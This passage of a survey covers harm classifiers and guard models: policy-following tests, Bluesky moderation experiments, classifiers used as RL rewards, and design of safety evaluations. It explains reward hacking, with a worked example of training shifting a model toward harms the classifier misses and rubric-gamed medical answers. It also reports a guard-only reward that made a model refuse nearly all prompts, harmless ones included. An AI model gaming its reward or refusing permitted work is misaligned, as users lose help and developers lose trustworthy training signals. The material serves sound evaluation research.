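| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised guard scores highest on the benchmark released with it. This is the usual cross-dataset drop, and it occurs even though both guards receive the rules in words. Different base rates can't explain it, because about half of the examples in each test set are violations. Unfamiliar text probably explains much of DynaGuard's 25-point deficit, because DynaGuard was developed for conversations rather than records of an agent's actions. Putting a policy in the prompt can correct for concept shift, but it doesn't help a guard interpret an unfamiliar kind of record.

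Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *UNIGUARD*. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and an agent's record, and trained a small guard to treat the versions alike. The guard's F1 on DynaBench rose from 0.57 to 0.75, about the same as DynaGuard-4B's, although the guard's training wasn't built around custom policies. Adding policy examples to the training mainly improved results on PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of web agents' actions. A good DynaBench score may therefore reflect familiarity with the format as much as policy-following.

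Scores can also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 0.70 for Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model on DynaBench, while Feng and colleagues report 0.04, so scores are safe to compare only within one paper.

### Rules compared with examples

A prompt can also contain past decisions instead of rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on the social network Bluesky, using models that read text and images. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

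The written policy has about 3,000 words in three parts: descriptions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, whose software assigns some of the labels. With label descriptions alone, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

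The other prompt contained posts that Bluesky had moderated, ten for each label, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. Choosing the moderated posts most similar to the one under review worked worse, because the models then flagged too many posts, especially as "rude".

The fairest comparison uses 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples, GPT-5.6 had 0.41 and 0.42, and Google's open model Gemma 4 had 0.52 and 0.47. Bluesky's existing system had 0.22. The published precision and recall fit a test with just 24 unsafe posts, and these counts:

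| System | Policy text: unsafe posts found | Policy text: false alarms | Examples: unsafe posts found | Examples: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 | 21 | 56 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 48 |

Gemini's two scores differ by a single false alarm. The other two models' F1 scores are also similar, but examples helped these models find more of the unsafe posts and roughly doubled their false alarms. One possible reason is that the prompt contained far more harmful examples than safe ones, which could suggest that most posts are harmful, so a different mix might give a different result.

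Examples also make classification slower and more expensive, because the model has to process all the example posts and their images every time. Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with them, and the two commercial models cost roughly three times as much. Since F1 is similar either way, the written policy is the better choice.

Specialised guards again followed the text poorly. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose Llama 4 model it came from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, a guard that Mistral's researchers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the corresponding general-purpose Mistral model. Together with DynaGuard's result in the rule-deletion test, this suggests that safety training can weaken a model's ability to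 follow a policy, though PolicyShiftGuard shows that it doesn't have to.

### What a written policy leaves open

Written policies are most useful when rules change often, labelled examples are scarce, and the model is a strong general-purpose one. Training on labels works better when there are many of them and the definition is stable. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Such classifiers are also faster, and OpenAI uses small ones to select content for its slower reasoning model to examine.

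Labelled examples also reflect decisions that nobody wrote down. This helps a developer who wants to reproduce an annotation team's habits, including its mistakes, but it is a drawback when the written rules are meant to be the standard. Majumdar and colleagues judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky's system had flagged to be safe, so examples from that system can teach a model to flag posts that the policy allows.

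Even a long policy doesn't determine every label. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had labelled differently under the same full policy. One post insulted Christ in crude sexual terms and extended the insult to the reader. Gemma labelled it "intolerance" because it targeted Christian beliefs, Qwen labelled it "rude" because of the language, and the policy had a rule to support each label.

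Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had made the better decision. Their kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labels of safe or unsafe. Low agreement is unsurprising because they judged only posts on which models had already disagreed, but these are the posts a policy is supposed to settle. When one model labeled a post "rude" and the other labeled it "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision in 40% of cases.

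Bluesky could add a rule about which label takes priority when an insult is both crude and aimed at a religion. That would settle the post about Christ, but moderators would probably still have to agree on a set of labelled examples to decide how crude a post has to be to count as "rude".

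## When a harm classifier becomes a reward

When a guard model only filters responses, a mistake affects one response at a time. Developers also use harm classifiers to train language models, where a mistake can change how the model answers everyone. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. A reward model is a model trained to provide these scores.

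### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise reward model scores each response by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a safety reward model of this kind, trained to distinguish "safe" from "unsafe" responses using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled under predefined guidelines. It judges the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer. In the published formula, its only input is the response, not the guidelines, so it learns the operational definition behind the labels, as an ordinary harm classifier does.

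Pairwise training uses comparisons instead. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better or less harmful one. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, developers usually assume that the chance of preferring response 1 to response 0 depends on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

If r₁ is 2 points higher than r₂, the first response has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change that chance, so pairwise scores have no built-in boundary between safe and harmful. If both responses explain how to build a bomb, the vaguer one still gets the higher score.

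*PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University, has both kinds of label. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used it to train a safety reward model and found that pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses made the model do worse on the paper's own test. It kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which were 51,166 of more than 300,000.

### How training enlarges a mismatch

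Suppose a user asks for an insulting joke about colleagues. The developer's definition of harm covers insults to both men and women, but the harm classifier flags only insults to women. The reward is a helpfulness score (3 for an insulting joke, 1 for a harmless one), minus 10 if the classifier flags the response.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable probabilities are

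new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If the original model writes harmless jokes 60% of the time, insults to women 38% and insults to men 2%, the probabilities change like this:

| Response | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless joke | 1 | 60% | 80% | 35% | 1% |
| Insult to women | −7 | 38% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
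| Insult to men | 3 | 2% | 20% | 65% | 99% |

The classifier misclassifies 2% of responses before optimisation and 99% after the strongest optimisation, although it hasn't changed. As optimisation gets stronger, the share of responses it labels harmful falls almost to zero, while the share that are harmful by the developer's definition falls from 40% to 20% and then rises to 99%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation increases the bias instead of the true reward. In the example, the bias is the missing 10-point penalty for insults to men. Gao and colleagues, cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), found a similar rise and fall in experiments, where optimising a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score from a second,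 "gold" reward model.

The mismatch grows so much here because the helpfulness score is higher for responses the classifier misses. If the reward depended only on the classifier, with 1 for an unflagged response and 0 for a flagged one, the same formula would raise insults to men from 2% to at most 3.2%. A mismatch can therefore stay small if nothing else in the reward favours the disputed responses.

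Training can also create covariate shift. A reward model usually learns from a fixed set of responses, but the language model's responses change during training. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) notes that these responses can move outside the reward model's training data and receive improper rewards. DeepSeek's developers found that longer training on preference-based rewards may lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

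### Qwen3Guard as a reward

The Qwen Team used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. Write x for the prompt, t for the model's reasoning and y for its final answer. The guard-only reward is

r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard labels both t and y "safe", and 0 otherwise.

"Controversial" counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a reward model for helpfulness:

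- r = min(−10, WorldPM(x, y)) if t or y is unsafe
- r = min(−5, WorldPM(x, y)) if y is a refusal
- r = WorldPM(x, y) otherwise

Under the hybrid reward, a refusal scores at most −5, even when the request is harmful. The highest-scoring response is a useful answer that the guard does not classify as unsafe. The formula does not specify whether a "controversial" answer gets the −10 penalty.

All the training prompts were harmful requests, some of them disguised, so the guard-only reward gave the model no reason to answer anything. The Qwen Team tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. It avoided using Qwen3Guard to score safety and used two other judges, the much larger Qwen3-235B and WildGuard. WildGuard also identified refusals. Arena-Hard is a separate test of answer quality:

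| Mode and reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
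| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the non-thinking version must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. The hybrid reward fixed this, but performance dropped modestly elsewhere. For example, accuracy on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2% in thinking mode.

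The hybrid reward's measured effect depends on the judge. In non-thinking mode, it cut unsafe responses from 35.3% to 1.9% (a 95% reduction) according to WildGuard, but from 52.5% to 13.5% (a 74% reduction) according to Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B, the stricter judge, isn't fully independent of the reward, since an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

The figures also imply that, before training, WildGuard accepted at least 33% of the responses that Qwen3-235B labelled unsafe, and at least 86% after hybrid training. This fits the worked example, in which training removes the harm that everyone recognises and leaves the disputed cases. But it would also happen if Qwen3-235B were simply stricter and training removed the worst responses first.

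### HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

Two of the main public datasets for training models to be harmless define harmlessness differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowd workers produced the harmlessness data in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They tried to provoke a model into harmful responses over several turns, and at each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses. The label records only which response was worse, so the other may still be harmful.

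PKU-SafeRLHF pairs each question with two responses and labels each response safe or unsafe. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) lists insults, crime, emotional harm and privacy among the dataset's harm categories. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version with 83,400 entries from 28 annotators, who had help from GPT-4. Unlike HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF can record that both responses in a pair are harmful.

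Buyl and colleagues checked annotators' choices in both datasets against a list of principles and found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, trained reward models on each of two datasets and tested them on the other. One was HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. The other was Beaver Safe, a set of safety comparisons from the project behind PKU-SafeRLHF. They used three methods: standard pairwise training; DPO, which trains a language model directly on the pairs and derives rewards from its probabilities; and their own method, HAF, which combines the two. These are the shares of pairs that the Mistral-7B models ranked correctly:

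| Method | HH test, trained on HH | HH test, trained on Beaver Safe | Beaver Safe test, trained on Beaver Safe | Beaver Safe test, trained on HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7% | 70.5% | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| DPO | 70.3% | 68.9% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| HAF | 73.1% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 76.7% |

Models trained on Beaver Safe score only 1 to 2 points lower on HH-RLHF than models trained on HH-RLHF itself, while the loss in the other direction is 7 to 22 points. Base rates can't explain this difference, because every pair has exactly one preferred response, so guessing scores 50% on both datasets. The loss on HH-RLHF is small partly because even models trained on it get more than a quarter of its pairs wrong, which leaves less accuracy to lose. Beaver Safe also supplied almost four times as many training pairs as HH-RLHF.

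The experiment is the closest equivalent to the cross-dataset tests of harm classifiers, but like most of them it doesn't separate definitions from texts.

In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but their results are much harder to interpret. They fine-tuned language models and measured the reward margin, which is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability from training minus the increase in the rejected response's. With ordinary DPO, a model trained on HH-RLHF had a margin of 1.3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself had −5.4. A negative margin means training favoured the rejected responses, so by this measure the second model had not learned its own dataset's preferences. The comparison therefore can't show how well either definition transfers.

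### Which refusal gets the highest score

Reward models also differ in which kinds of refusal they reward. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five responses to a risky request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information without usable details or an open refusal.

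In the study, 480 people judged 3,840 interactions. Participants liked full compliance most, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. Among the other responses, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues then scored the five kinds of response with five public reward models and GPT-4o. On 440 requests that look harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whether the stated motive was benign or malicious, while others ranked it lower. Among the other kinds of response, partial compliance often ranked last. Several models ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious.

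These differences may not all come from definitions of harm. Some reward models may give more weight to helpfulness, and writing style may affect all of their scores. User preferences can't show which ranking is right, because the participants also liked help with malicious requests.

The definition of "refusal" also affects the reward. The judge prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has five levels of refusal, and a response that hedges and omits key details is at level 2. A yes-or-no label must classify such a response as either a refusal or not. Under Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward, that classification determines whether the response can score above −5.

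### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

Even experts' pairwise preferences can diverge from safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, who also rated medical answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2. A rating of −1 or −2 counted as a failure. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second to last in preference, failed in 6.8%.

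Across the 12 models in the published table, the rank correlation between preference and failure rate is close to zero (−0.06). The paper gives −0.64 for its plot of the two measures, but the table doesn't reproduce that value. The models also answered different mixes of questions, so differences in difficulty could hide a real relationship.

Comparing two answers avoids that problem, and the disagreement is much smaller. Clinicians rated the preferred answer less harmless than the rejected one in only 4.0% of cases, equally harmless in 42.0%, and more harmless in 54.0%. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer was rated more harmless 93% of the time.

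When two answers are equally harmless, the preference between them depends on something else, and a reward model still learns from it. Length, clarity and completeness predicted preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.59 against 0.55). But the two sets of features overlap a lot, and clarity and completeness do make a medical answer better.

### Where the evidence stops

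The claim that poor classifier transfer leads to harmful training is partly inference. Researchers have found that reward models lose accuracy on another preference dataset, that they rank refusals differently, and that rewards from a guard model can completely change how often a language model refuses. But none of the studies above trained copies of one language model on rewards that differed only in their definition of harm. Elhassan and colleagues trained no models, and Zheng and colleagues only suggest that inconsistent reward models could lead to different safety behaviour.

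A language model may also fail to learn the reward model's definition of harm. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models can closely reproduce annotators' priorities among principles, but that reinforcement learning may not pass these priorities on to the language model. The mismatch between definitions could therefore be larger or smaller in the trained language model than in the reward model.

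The closest controlled evidence comes mostly from simulated robots. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) combined preferences from users who had different goals but agreed on what was unsafe. The reward model ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but gave too much reward to the goals of the majority, who had supplied ten times as much data. They also proved that if one group's share of the data is large enough, the learned ranking matches that group's completely. This implies that if annotators disagree about what is unsafe, a minority's definition could disappear from the reward.

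### Writing the reward as rules

One response to these problems is to state the desired behaviour explicitly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes OpenAI's version, which writes down the preferred style of refusal instead of leaving it to annotators' taste. Developers first decide whether a prompt calls for a firm refusal, a gentler "safe refusal" or an answer. A language model then answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains judgmental language about the user's request. Rules for each type of prompt use these results to rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable.

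Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward offers some evidence that explicit rules work. It penalises refusals directly, and the model trained with it refused far less often than the one trained with the guard-only reward, though the helpfulness score also changed. But the language model that checks the rules still needs to apply them as intended. OpenAI's researchers report that they had to revise the prompts for these checks repeatedly and that the choice of grading model had a large effect.

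Rewards can also use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in HealthBench, physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. But a model can meet the criteria while its answers get worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric-based judge preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

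About 90% of the rubric's weight was on what an answer should include, so longer answers could collect more points. The trained model met more of these criteria but fewer of those about what to leave out. Some safety criteria required only advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a standard disclaimer satisfies. This weighting is a particular problem for harm, because a definition of harm mostly concerns what a response must not contain.

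*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one countermeasure, which is to leave out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model cannot optimise for a fixed list. To detect reward hacking, the researchers score responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between the two scores can mean that one judge is stricter, while a widening gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. This comparison can't detect a mistake both judges share. If neither judge counts insults to men as harmful, a model could produce more of them without widening the gap.

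## Building a safety evaluation whose notion of harm holds

A typical safety evaluation for a language model has a set of prompts, a judge that labels the model's responses, and a score such as the share labeled harmful. The judge is often another language model. If the judge's definition of harm changes, the score can change even though the model being tested hasn't.

### One rule everywhere or a rule for each context

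A definition of harm can be stable in two senses. It can give a text the same label everywhere, or it can give the text different labels in different contexts, such as countries or products, under a rule stated in advance. In both cases, the rule for assigning labels stays the same until somebody announces a change.

The main argument for a uniform rule is that it makes scores comparable, because a developer can't improve its model's score by redefining harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers, one of whom hoped that benchmarks could be used to hold companies accountable in this way. A uniform rule can also protect people whom local rules leave out. Korre and colleagues found neither gender nor sexual orientation in the hate speech laws of three countries, so an evaluation that followed those laws could miss attacks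 on women and gay people.

The argument for a context-dependent rule is that some differences in what counts as harmful are legitimate. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but fine elsewhere. Accurate journalism has to describe violence and drug use, which general-purpose chatbots often restrict.

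Pluralists object to applying a single definition of harm across cultures and uses, because it imposes one group's values on everyone else. Writing a separate rule for each country only partly answers this objection, since people within a country also disagree. One of the interviewed developers wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views instead of enforcing one correct answer. An evaluation can do that by reporting what share of each group objects to a response. But a company still has to define harm when it decides how many objections are enough to block the response.

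It helps to separate the description of a response from the verdict on it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use a standard that does this. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Raters give each response two scores from 0 to 2:

- Legitimization is 0 if the response condemns or refuses the harmful behaviour, 1 if it is neutral, and 2 if it treats the behaviour as acceptable.
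- Enablement is 0 if the response gives no help, 1 if it gives only common knowledge, and 2 if it gives usable help.

A separate document gives the rules for turning the scores into verdicts. In nine of the benchmark's eleven harm categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A newspaper and a children's app could apply different rules to the same scores without relabeling the responses.

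The scores don't fully separate description from policy, because raters apply stricter standards when scoring child sexual exploitation. The scores are also less reliable than the verdicts. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 responses, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 for Legitimization and 0.63 for Enablement. One reason may be that a disagreement between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the verdict, though it would under a stricter policy that also counted a 1 as harmful.

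### What a safety score measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer has construct validity because its reading rises and falls with temperature. A safety score may rise even when the model is no safer, because the model got better at recognising test prompts or the judge became more lenient.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A pass rate is the main or only result for 79% of them. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels.

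They also propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often people make that type of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests in one benchmark and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.14% of requests were hateful or toxic and 5.93% were sexual. Multiplying gives about 69 unrefused hateful or toxic requests per million requests and about 9,000 unrefused sexual ones. The published figure for sexual content is lower, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and it doesn't account for how severe the harm is.

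A single score can also combine several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted by Stanford University. Four of its datasets seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so those datasets barely distinguish between models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

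If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per language model, together with each item's difficulty and a few other properties, should predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the results from 81 models on 398 items and predicting them from the rest. The best statistical model with one number per language model gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72% (the geometric mean implied by its log-loss of 0.322). Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text raised that to 77%.

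Copyright differed most from the other two. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends largely on what it memorised, yet the lyrics items make up a quarter of the score. Removing them made a single number fit better, but two numbers still predicted slightly better.

The mixture also affected comparisons between companies. Among models with similar overall scores, those from OpenAI and Anthropic passed 13 items at clearly different rates. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one item still showed a clear difference. This shows that the choice of overall score can create apparent differences on individual items. The companies' models may still behave differently, because the matching can hide real differences.

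Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a more basic problem in R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents. It asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and reports F1 for the unsafe class. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

When 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, only 0.012 more than the program. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly, would give the program 0.5 and o3-mini 0.76.

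Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well by failing at the tasks. AgentHarm's rankings agreed much better with those from a jailbreak test that also measures compliance with harmful requests. After adjustment for general knowledge, the rank correlation between these two tests was 0.72, although the plausible range runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

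The interviews help explain why such problems persist. Most of the five developers didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one regularly updated his. Those in industry evaluated their own products with internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Some developers saw disagreement between raters as a defect to remove, while others saw it as a real property of safety. The sample was small and recruited mainly through the researchers' own network, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

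### An evaluation in eight steps

These findings and the earlier transfer experiments suggest the following design:

1. Write the definition as components: the groups it protects, the acts it covers, the exceptions, and any context that changes the label. State whether the label applies to the prompt, the response or both, since Mishra and colleagues found that prompt labels predict response labels poorly.
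2. Write pairs of items that differ in one component and fall on opposite sides of a boundary, for example a slur used as an insult and the same slur quoted in a complaint. HateCheck and *DEFVERIFY* contain useful material for this. Count a pair as correct only if the judge labels both items correctly, as the Policy Shift Score does.
3. Label one set of items under every definition that matters to the evaluation. This gives the label overlap between definitions without any difference in texts. If annotators have recorded the components, a program can derive most of the labels.
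4. Keep every annotator's vote. A three-to-two split and a unanimous vote then remain distinguishable, and researchers can check whether groups of annotators disagree systematically.
5. Choose thresholds before testing, on separate items. The Qwen Team's practice of using Qwen3Guard's better mode for each benchmark shows how much a later choice can flatter a system.
6. Report a confusion matrix and the base rate for each category of harm. Readers can then recalculate the scores for their own base rate.
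7. Use at least two judges, preferably from different developers, and publish how often they disagree in each category.
8. Keep a fixed set of responses with human labels, and run the old and new versions on it whenever the policy, the judge or the judge's prompt changes.

The judges need testing as well as the models. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered definitions, one of which counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", so the words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to trigger a learned definition. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced.

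A context-dependent definition helps little if the judge ignores the context. Neutral label names are easy to try. Removing a rule from the policy, as in the earlier test of DynaGuard, shows whether the judge was using that rule.

Language models used as safety judges can disagree a lot about some harms and hardly at all about others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge about 350 responses. The models' verdicts were fairly close on violence and crime. On subjects such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other models mostly accepted them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) likewise found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on jailbreaks and warns against treating one judge's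 result as the truth.

Raw agreement can hide this kind of problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict in six languages. When judging the safety of advice, Cohere's Command A did so 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly everything the same label. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent when judging violence, at 94.7%, but its alpha was 0.80. Publishing both raw agreement and alpha lets readers tell these cases apart.

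A judge's error rates may not carry over to new responses. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 859 responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all were harmless. Yet in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower there, probably because the human-labelled responses were harder to judge. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's scores. The human-labelled set should include a random sample of the responses that the evaluation will score.

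The same benchmark shows why retesting matters. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller increase isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. Running both judges on the same responses would have isolated the effect of changing the judge.

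Publishing everything lets model developers train on the test items. One of the interviewed benchmark developers considers a prompt valid only until he shares it. MLCommons withholds its jailbreak prompts and the judge's exact configuration for similar reasons. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition, the confusion matrices and some of the pairs, and to give outside auditors access to the rest.

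### Two models that swap places

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and human raters apply the MLCommons scales. "Legitimizes" and "enables" mean a score of 2:

| Response | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimizes only | 20 | 130 |
| Enables only | 60 | 20 |
| Legitimizes and enables | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 900 | 840 |

Model X tends to disapprove of a harmful plan and then explain how to carry it out, while Model Y tends to approve of the plan without offering usable help.

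If a judge counts a 2 on either scale as harmful, X gives harmful responses to 10% of the prompts and Y to 16%, so X looks safer. If a company then switches to a judge that counts only usable help, the rates for the same responses become 8% for X and 3% for Y, and Y looks safer. Both gaps are too large to be sampling noise. A reader who sees only the two totals might conclude that Y had improved. The table shows that the models fail in different ways, so each company can decide which failure matters more for its product.

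Errors can also reverse the order while the definition stays the same. Suppose the first judge misses 16% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rates are

- X: 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.9%
- Y: 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 17.6%

The order is still correct because the judge makes the same errors on both models. Suppose X writes longer answers and the judge wrongly flags 11% of its harmless ones. X's measured rate rises to 18.3%, and Y looks safer. Maple and colleagues grade models relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error that all models share but not errors that affect one model more than another. A confusion matrix for each model would show this difference.

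### What the procedure costs

Human labels are the main expense. A thorough evaluation might have ten boundaries with 20 pairs each, plus 1,000 model responses, and three annotators for every item. That is 1,400 items and 4,200 judgements, or 140 hours at two minutes per judgement. For comparison, Maple and colleagues used 1,179 judgements for 859 responses. Nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 responses, and one person labelled each of the others.

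Labelling harm takes more work in subjects that require expertise. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed worked on mental health, where even clinicians struggled to agree on what was harmful. He needed several training sessions, group discussions and rounds of labelling.

A version that takes less labelling time can concentrate human labelling where the automated judges disagree. Suppose two judges score 1,000 responses. Both flag 70, exactly one flags 80, and neither flags the other 850. Two people label all 150 flagged responses and a random 100 of the 850. They also label 50 boundary pairs covering the five components most in dispute. Counting each pair as two items, they label 350 items and make 700 judgements, which takes about 23 hours.

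In the confusion matrices, each of the 100 responses randomly chosen from the 850 unflagged ones counts as 8.5 responses. If the annotators find no harm among the 100, up to about 3% of the 850, or roughly 25 responses, could be harmful. If 90 of the 150 flagged responses are harmful, the two judges together may have found anywhere from 78% to all of the harmful responses. This range is precise enough to reveal a badly mismatched judge, but not to distinguish two models that differ by a few points.

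A much smaller sample would leave too few harmful responses to estimate recall. Labelling only the responses that the judges flagged would take even less work, but it would miss any harmful responses that both judges overlooked. Two annotators cannot represent the views of several communities, so an evaluation meant for many countries needs a larger panel.

Later rounds take less work. When only the judge changes, the human labels remain valid and the retest takes only computing time. When a policy changes how existing components combine, a program can recalculate the labels. People have to review the items again only if the new policy depends on something they never recorded, such as whether the speaker belongs to the group.

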